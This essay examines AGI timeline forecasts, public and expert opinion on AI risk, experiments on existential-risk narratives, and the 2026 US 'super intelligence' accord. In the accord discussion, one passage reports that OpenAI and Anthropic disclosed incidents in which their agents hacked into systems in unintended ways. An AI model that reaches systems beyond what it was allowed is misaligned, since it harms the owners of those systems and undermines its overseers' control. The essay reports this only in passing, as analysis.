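A more recent survey shows how much the definition matters. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports what 103 researchers told the news site Cybernews in early October 2026. About 22% thought AGI already existed, though with so few respondents the true figure could easily be 15% or 30%. Another 24% expected it within two years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. That is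 a much lower standard than doing every task better than any worker, but 52% still thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

### Kurzweil's dates beside other people's

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the industry. It also asks superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers from April and May 2026. AGI here means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

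- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

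The experts' dates are conditional on AGI arriving. With an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and half of that chance falling before 2050, the chance by 2050 is only about 40%. The experts put three quarters of the 80% before 2065, which makes the chance 60% by then, so it reaches 50% at around 2057. This calculation is rough because the median answers to separate questions may not be consistent with each other.

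Oddly, this panel gives a later date than the 2042 date from AI Impacts. Machines that did every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than any worker would easily meet the panel's definition of AGI, so AGI in this sense should come first. But the panel includes many people who don't do AI research, and its members had to predict when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which could be years after someone built it.

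Kurzweil has described his 2029 prediction in several ways, so each version needs its own comparison:

| Kurzweil's prediction | Closest question that others have answered | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| A computer passes a long Turing test by the end of 2029 | Will Kurzweil win his bet with Kapor? (Metaculus, October 2025) | 85% yes |
| AI matches the most skilled people in most fields by 2029 | When will AI outperform top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations? (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) | About 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 |
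| AI does everything any human can do, but better, by 2029 | When could machines do every task better and more cheaply? (AI Impacts, 2024) | 50% by 2042 |
| People multiply their intelligence by merging with AI by 2045 | Will machines be vastly better than people at every profession within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence? (AI Impacts, 2023) | 60% yes |

On the second and third versions, Kurzweil predicts a much earlier date than the experts do. He has kept to 2029, but the researchers' forecasts have moved closer to it. In 2016 they expected machines to be able to do every task 32 years after his date, and by 2024 the gap was 13 years. Even in 2023 they gave a 10% chance that such machines would be possible by 2027, so they considered 2029 unlikely but not absurd.

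The comparison for 2045 is poor because machines could become vastly better than people without anyone merging with them. If high-level machine intelligence came in 2042, the thirty years would also run until 2072.

Predictions on forecasting platforms have been closer to Kurzweil's. The main Metaculus question on general AI requires a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car, and do very well on exams and programming problems. In 2020 the typical forecast was about fifty years away. By the end of 2024 it was about 2031, and it has stayed in the early 2030s since. Anyone can take part, and people who choose to forecast AI in their spare time may expect more of it than others do.

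The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, expects even faster progress. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over most AI research during 2027. Later that year, the group's forecasters moved their own dates further into the future, and in the spring of 2026 they moved them closer again. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five kinds of forecasters and finds that all have shortened their estimates in recent years and none seems especially reliable.

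The earliest dates have come from company leaders. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in early 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first report on the institute's panel, found that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of such predictions.

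### How earlier forecasts turned out

The founders of AI were much too optimistic. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Experts surveyed in 2012 and 2013 were more cautious. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports that they gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and expected superintelligence within another thirty years. The survey's standard for high-level machine intelligence was easier to meet than AI Impacts', because a machine only had to do most professions as well as a typical person.

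It is too early to judge those dates, but some nearer ones can be checked. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to translate languages well by 2024, write good high-school essays by 2026 and drive trucks by 2027. The translation date was about right. ChatGPT could write the essays in 2022, four years early. Driverless trucks already run on a few American routes, so the truck forecast was not far off either.

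Forecasters have done worse on mathematics. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). One surprise proves little, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But the researchers in the 2023 survey also expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. AI systems were proving new theorems by 2026, so that forecast is probably much too late.

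The panel also forecast slow progress for 2026. The experts predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours in April. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030. If horizons doubled only every seven months, roughly their average rate from 2019 to 2025, they would pass eight hours in early 2027.

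These errors all concern mathematics or programming, where a computer can often check the answer. They are little evidence of whether the experts are also too cautious about physical work. In 2023 the researchers thought it would take 17 years before a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new house, and nothing since then has made that estimate look unreasonable.

Company leaders, by contrast, have sometimes overestimated progress. Gizmodo also mentions Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, which few researchers would say came true. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself. Skill at forecasting exam scores may not carry over to predicting AGI.

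### When the public expects it, and how worried people are

In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, the median American expected sentient AI within five years, and one in five thought that some AI was already sentient. But public respondents to a 2026 Forecasting Research Institute survey did not expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success until 2037, seven years later than the experts did. People may find it easier to imagine a machine with feelings than one that reliably does a day's work, because chatbots talk as if they had feelings.

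Many Americans also think AI could destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, in which 53% called this somewhat or very likely and 63% thought AI would likely become too advanced for humans to control. In a September 2026 poll, about two thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The higher figure doesn't show that fear has grown, because a person can see a moderate risk of something they consider unlikely. Despite these fears, 85% of those in the YouGov survey who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

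In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. But AI experts tend to expect more good from AI than the public does. In a Pew Research Center study published in 2025 and cited by Portfolio, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

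The Forecasting Research Institute found a much smaller gap in 2026, with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expecting a positive effect. This probably reflects the sample rather than a sudden rise in public hope, because many of the public participants had taken part in earlier research and were unusually engaged. Weighting them to match the population by age or education would not correct for that.

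People in some Asian countries are less worried about AI than Americans are. In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans and 19% of Indians. But people who welcome AI in daily life might still oppose building a superintelligence. Among researchers, those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others.

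### Whether anyone should build it

The Sentience Institute found in 2023 that 63% of Americans supported a ban on AI more intelligent than humans. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 and found that 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The 64% includes people who would welcome a safe superintelligence as well as people who never want one, so it doesn't show that most Americans oppose superintelligence in principle.

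Less drastic measures get broader support. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a poll for the AI Policy Institute, another group that favours regulation, in which 83% wanted to regulate AI or slow it down. Someone who wants a law on deepfakes and someone who wants to stop all AGI research could both give that answer.

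Researchers were more divided in 2024, when 34% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34% chose faster progress and 29% chose the current speed. In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. Opinion may have shifted, since a series of AI security incidents occurred between the two surveys, but the surveys had different questions and respondents.

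Pollsters rarely ask whether people agree with Lovelock, Moravec and Shiller that it would be acceptable for machines to replace humans. Support for bans suggests that most Americans would say no. But people may support a ban because they fear that AI will kill them or their children. Some of them might accept Shiller's proposal, in which humanity dwindles over many generations without force. Others who are happy to see AI cure diseases might find even a peaceful succession appalling.

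### Powerful AI without a singularity

Probably few of the people in these surveys have read Lovelock or Kurzweil, and they can agree that AI will become very powerful without agreeing with either of them. For example, a researcher might expect machines that can do every task by 2042. That date would be typical in AI Impacts' survey, and it is a few years before 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. But she might also expect progress to continue at about its present speed after that, people to stay in charge, and hardly anyone to want a computer in their brain. She would then be rejecting the intelligence explosion, the succession of machines to humanity, and the merger of humans with machines.

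Conversely, someone who has never heard of the singularity might think that AI will escape human control within ten years and become the leading intelligence on Earth. That view is close to Lovelock's succession, but the person may not share his confidence that the machines would keep the peace. The 53% of Americans who thought AI likely to destroy humanity clearly do not share it.

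## Whether such visions change what people expect

People who have never read Lovelock or Kurzweil may still have picked up some of their ideas from films, headlines or AI company leaders. Visions of machine successors could give people words for talking about AI, change what they believe will happen, or change how companies spend money and governments make law. Each effect needs its own evidence, because people can pick up a word without changing what they expect, and a change in expectations may not affect what they do.

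### From a magazine essay to an executive order

The word "singularity" took about forty years to spread from Vinge's 1983 essay in *Omni* to the leaders of the AI industry. "Superintelligence" spread faster, helped by Bostrom's 2014 book of that name. Fisher and Severini note that Altman, Musk, Gates and the investor Peter Thiel all endorsed it. Klainerman recalls that on 23 February 2025 Musk said, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." That June, Altman went further in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

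An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can return. Vinge used the black hole to suggest a future that nobody could see into, whereas Altman uses it to describe a change that nobody can reverse. Altman adds that so far the change is "much less weird than it seems like it should be". Fortune (2025) reported a heated argument on social media over whether he was right.

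Others still hold the idea of the singularity but no longer use the term. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, avoids presenting himself as a believer in the singularity. But Fisher and Severini point out that he still expects exponential progress to continue until people can barely understand or control it.

The U.S. government adopted the term "Super Intelligence" in September 2026. After a summit that month, it announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which the Chinese statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to use "Super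 Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

According to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order's new term, "super intelligence", for now means the same as "artificial intelligence" in existing US law. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals people have set. It therefore includes spam filters, which are far from what Bostrom meant by "superintelligence".

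Trump's reasons for choosing the name "super intelligence" had little to do with Bostrom. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes him as saying "the word super is the best word of all and it's the simplest". The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reports that he chose the name after an online poll whose other options included "extreme" and "supreme" intelligence. It also found that a month later, agencies had begun to change their websites and documents, but researchers at the Pentagon and the national laboratories still said "AI" and then corrected themselves. The order could matter more if Congress adopts a new legal definition, which Trump's science adviser had to propose by late November.

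### What stories and headlines do to beliefs

Stories about intelligent machines are much older than AI. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal went through about 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear:

| Hope | The fear that goes with it |
|---|---|
| Immortality: machines let people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose what made them human |
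| Ease: machines do the work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more |
| Gratification: machines give pleasure and company | Alienation: people stop needing each other |
| Dominance: machines give their owners power | Uprising: machines take the power for themselves |

Kurzweil's prediction that humans will merge with machines belongs in the top row, and his critics mostly raise the fear listed beside it. Lovelock's prediction that machines will succeed humans is unusual because he accepts human obsolescence and asks readers to be glad of it.

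When Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan described these eight visions to about 1,000 British adults, only ease and longer life excited more people than they worried. A year earlier, the Royal Society had warned in *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter* (2018) that exaggerated hopes and fears could distort debate and affect research, funding and regulation. The warning is plausible, but a catalogue of stories and a survey of feelings can't show that the stories caused the feelings. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found in 2018 that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons, but people who already distrust such weapons may also enjoy such films.

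Experiments can test whether such visions change what people expect by randomly assigning what participants read. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three between February and June 2024, with 10,800 American and British participants in total. In the main groups, each participant read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about harms AI already does, such as bias and misinformation, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would be similar across groups.

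People who had read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The difference was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, roughly equivalent to one person in four moving up a point. On a ten-point scale the difference was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run. They had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four of those would seem to be supported by chance.

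A live event may change expectations more than a headline does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that predicts human extinction if anybody builds superintelligence. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly lasting loss of human power, assuming little interference with AI companies.

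Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but 61% of the audience gave the same answer both times. Most of the movement came from the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine of whom raised their estimate and none of whom lowered it. Two of the ten people who called themselves experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

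The Harvard result is weak evidence about the public. The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk on human extinction, and before it began they already put the risk at ten times the median that AI researchers gave in 2023. There was no control group, the speaker co-wrote the study, and some people may have given the answer they thought was expected. But the difference between newcomers and experts is believable because it matches a survey of AI experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that people who knew machine learning did not significantly change their views after reading short texts about AI risk, which makes sense if they already knew the arguments.

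### From a feeling to an opinion

Feeling close to a possible future doesn't always change what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different government policies. The subjects were cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and attacks on satellites (894 people). The risk felt closer to these participants than to people who read an expert's story on the same subject, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations respectively. An effect of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 64th.

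The effect on policy opinions depended on the subject. Measured against people who had co-written an unrelated story, the effect was 0.67 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.10 for science funding, too small to distinguish from chance. This may be because most people already have a view on science funding and few have one on satellite security. If so, stories about AI should have had more influence on policy opinions ten years ago than they have now.

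Climate researchers found a similar split. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) gave American parents letters written as if by people living in 2050. The letters made parents feel more for those people but did not detectably change their support for climate policy or their donations. A letter from the parent's own future child worked no better than one from a stranger.

Campaigners have run into the same difficulty with AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, conclude that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine and can't see their own place in the story. They say messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise more concern. Their organisations have an interest in finding messages that work, which is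 a reason to trust them, but it may also lead them to favour the approach they sell.

### How long the effects last

Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up, and Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience straight after the event. These studies therefore show what people think minutes after hearing about AI's future, but not whether they still think it a month later.

The best indication comes from research on persuasion in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a follow-up of 2,782 people five to ten months after an AI system or a skilled human had tried to change their minds in conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. If the 0.28-point difference produced by the headlines about existential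 threats faded at the same rate as the AI's effect, it would shrink to about 0.04 points.

Outside an experiment, though, people meet the same idea repeatedly in the news, in films and at work, rather than reading five headlines and then nothing for ten months. This repetition could sustain an effect that fades after a single exposure. It could also make people less responsive, as it seems to have done with the experts, who had already heard these ideas and did not change their views. No experiment has yet followed people through years of repeated exposure, the kind of influence that matters most here.

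### How a promise can help to fulfil itself

Visions may have more influence on a few investors and engineers than on the public. Sociologists of expectations, among them Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, study how promises about a technology help to bring it about. Moore's law is their standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. A prediction of this kind can become a cause in four steps:

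1. Somebody forecasts that chips will hold twice as many components in two years.
2. Other companies plan for it. Toolmakers design machines for the new chips, and software companies write programs that would run too slowly on the old ones.
3. The forecast becomes a deadline, because a chip-maker that misses it will lose customers to one that doesn't.
4. Chip-makers spend whatever it takes to meet the deadline, and their success makes people believe the next forecast.

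Suppose a toolmaker is deciding whether to spend $1 billion on a new machine, which will earn $3 billion if chip-makers are ready for it on time and nothing if they aren't. If the toolmaker thinks they have a 20% chance of being ready, it can expect to earn $600 million and should not build the machine. If an industry timetable persuades it that the chance is 50%, it can expect to earn $1.5 billion and should build it, even though the technology is the same. From the 1990s until 2016, the chip industry published such timetables, which set out years ahead what every supplier would have to achieve.

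A shared promise can bring in money and people, but they succeed only if what was promised is physically possible. In 2000 Intel expected processors to run at 10 gigahertz by about 2011. The industry wanted and planned for this increase, but speeds stalled at around 4 gigahertz in the mid-2000s because faster processors ran too hot. Meanwhile the number of components on a chip kept doubling, which took the 18-fold rise in researchers that Bloom and colleagues measured.

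In AI, visions seem to have mattered most when there was little other evidence to judge by. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first investors after its founders sought him out through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Kurzweil had helped to start. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had helped DeepMind to get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman is right, Yudkowsky's two decades of warnings that superintelligence could kill everyone helped to create companies he wants to stop.

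Investors put in much larger sums later, when they had better reasons. The scaling laws of 2020 let developers predict how much a bigger model would improve, and ChatGPT showed in 2022 that the public would use the result. A scaling law can work like Moore's law, because companies can use it to estimate what they should get for their money and by when. The idea of the singularity is too vague for that. It could persuade a few rich people to invest early, but a bank would hardly have financed a data centre because of it.

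### The belief that AI is inevitable

Fisher and Severini make the broadest case that belief drives the technology. They call people who expect human-level AI soon and think it will change society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists think this is certain, and weak ones think it is probable. Fisher and Severini argue that the strong view requires being sure that intelligence doesn't need a biological body, that very long historical trends are a guide to the future, and that progress will stay exponential. They regard these as philosophical questions that technical knowledge can't settle.

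Vinge argued in 1993 that superhuman machines would give their owners such a great advantage that competitors would do anything to get them first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe it is.

They also suspect that some of the evidence cited for the belief only repeats it. Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts instead. But only 31% of the people invited to the later surveys replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the surveyors had organised. If many of them took their dates from the literature on the singularity, then citing both Kurzweil and the surveys counts the same opinion twice.

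This is a useful warning, but the thesis has several weaknesses. Fisher and Severini argue from books, essays and speeches, and offer no data on investment or law, so they can't show that companies would have spent less without the belief. Being first with a profitable product is attractive anyway. Companies also don't need certainty to race. If a company thought that the first AGI would be worth $10 trillion, even a 10% chance of building it would be worth $1 trillion. And evidence eventually bears on some of the disagreements they call philosophical. They themselves point out that Modis's ceiling of 72% for American internet use was wrong.

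Belief in superintelligence can also make people want to slow down. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Within two weeks António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, cited their warning when he proposed global governance of AI. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of risking human extinction. Klainerman reports that Coxon's posts got more than 170 million views within days and that politicians began to talk of federal oversight. These are among the clearest signs that such visions reach governments, though a speech and talk of oversight fall far short of legislation.

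### Do successors distract from present harms?

Many critics think talk of superintelligence has already done political harm. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, says that public conversation "is diverted toward science-fiction scenarios" while a few companies gather power. El Louadi, who quotes her, says that as a result money and attention go to dangers that may not exist, the largest companies present themselves as the only ones who can keep AI safe, and the public accepts present harms as necessary to avoid a catastrophe. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. Some of the academics and practitioners interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had the same worry, and one thought that people discuss superintelligence partly because Bostrom's book and others like it contain such "wonderful stories".

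Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this. If the objection is right, people who read about existential threats should care less about present harms. Compared with people who read nothing, their ratings of present harms changed as follows:

| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| How capable AI is of causing present harms (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 | Up 0.12, not significant after correction |
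| How likely these harms are within ten years (1 to 10) | Up 0.36, not significant after correction | Up 0.07, not significant |
| How much the harms would matter (1 to 10) | Down 0.42, on the borderline after correction | Up 0.11, not significant |

Only the drop of 0.42 supports the objection, and it did not recur. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The experiments are strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't distract people from bias or job losses.

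They are much weaker evidence about governments. A person can worry about one risk without worrying less about another, but a parliament has limited time and a regulator has a limited budget. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's new priorities included fraud, cyberattacks and child abuse, which are also present harms, so the change only partly resembles the displacement that critics fear. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

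El Louadi gives no figures for the money or attention he says is diverted, so his claim remains untested. In one small counterexample, Guterres cited the extinction warning at the launch of a UN paper on online misinformation, and added that the new AI must not distract people from the damage digital technology was already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to *Nature*, offers a different defence, arguing that if a possible harm is large enough, people should take it seriously even at a low probability, so it isn't enough for critics to call it speculative.

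### Stories, products or incidents?

Expectations may simply follow what AI does. If so, opinion should have changed when new systems appeared, and not when people published books about the future. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same question since 2021, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited:

| Survey | More concerned than excited | What had happened since the survey before |
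|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | |
| December 2022 | 38% | OpenAI had released ChatGPT two weeks earlier |
| August 2023 | 52% | ChatGPT had spread widely, GPT-4 had come out, and Hinton and the extinction statement had made headlines |
| August 2024 | 51% | Chatbots had improved, and Kurzweil had published *The Singularity Is Nearer* |
| June 2025 | 50% | Chatbots had improved again, and *AI 2027* had appeared |

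Nearly all the change came within eight months. Kurzweil's first prediction of human-level AI by 2029 was then more than twenty years old, so the idea alone had not been enough to alarm most people. But ChatGPT and the best-known warnings arrived in the same months, and the survey can't separate their effects. Neither explanation fits the later years well, because concern stayed level while AI systems became far more capable and predictions about them became more dramatic.

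AI researchers provide a better test, because most of them had probably heard of the singularity long before 2022. Their estimated date for machines that can do every task moved by one year between AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. New systems explain this much better than an old idea does, and Hinton and Hofstadter both said they had changed their minds because of the machines.

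Policymakers' views seem to have changed at about the same time. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares surveys from 2022 and 2023 and finds that Republican officials shifted towards majority support for regulating AI. Again, ChatGPT's release and the warnings both came between the two surveys.

For 2026, the wording of the White House accord is more informative than the polls, which asked different questions from earlier polls. The accord has "super intelligence" in its title, but its contents read like a response to that summer's security failures. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. Companies also promise that their models won't hack into systems in unintended ways. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super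 intelligence' accord*, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which their agents did this. A company that expected no intelligence explosion, and even one that expected AI to stay at its present level, would have reason to make every one of these commitments. The commitments are voluntary, so they are better evidence of what the signatories were worried about than of what anyone will do.

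Products can't be the whole explanation, however. Americans and South Koreans can use the same chatbots, but in 2025 Americans were about three times as likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. Differences in trust in government, hopes for the economy and familiar stories about robots could all contribute to the gap. Seeing a chatbot write a good essay also wouldn't by itself lead someone to expect machines to replace humanity. People who have seen *The Terminator* or read about the singularity already know a story in which that happens, and the new systems probably made it believable for many people.

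### The influence of the Novacene

Signs that Lovelock's book changed anyone's expectations are much harder to find. The scholars who use his word "Novacene" are mostly philosophers and critics who were already interested in Gaia or art. Fisher and Severini's history, which runs from Henry Adams to Altman and Suleyman, doesn't mention him. The experiments tested headlines and arguments about catastrophe, present harm and benefit, but none tested how people's views change when they read that machines will peacefully take over and look after the planet.

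Moore's law suggests why investors and engineers would have had little use for Lovelock's book. A promise attracts money when it includes what to build and by when. Kurzweil gave dates and a price for computing, which a company could plan around even if they were wrong. Lovelock gave no date, described nothing that anyone could sell, and expected the machines to do the important design work. He may have changed how some readers feel about being succeeded by machines, but no experiment has yet measured that.
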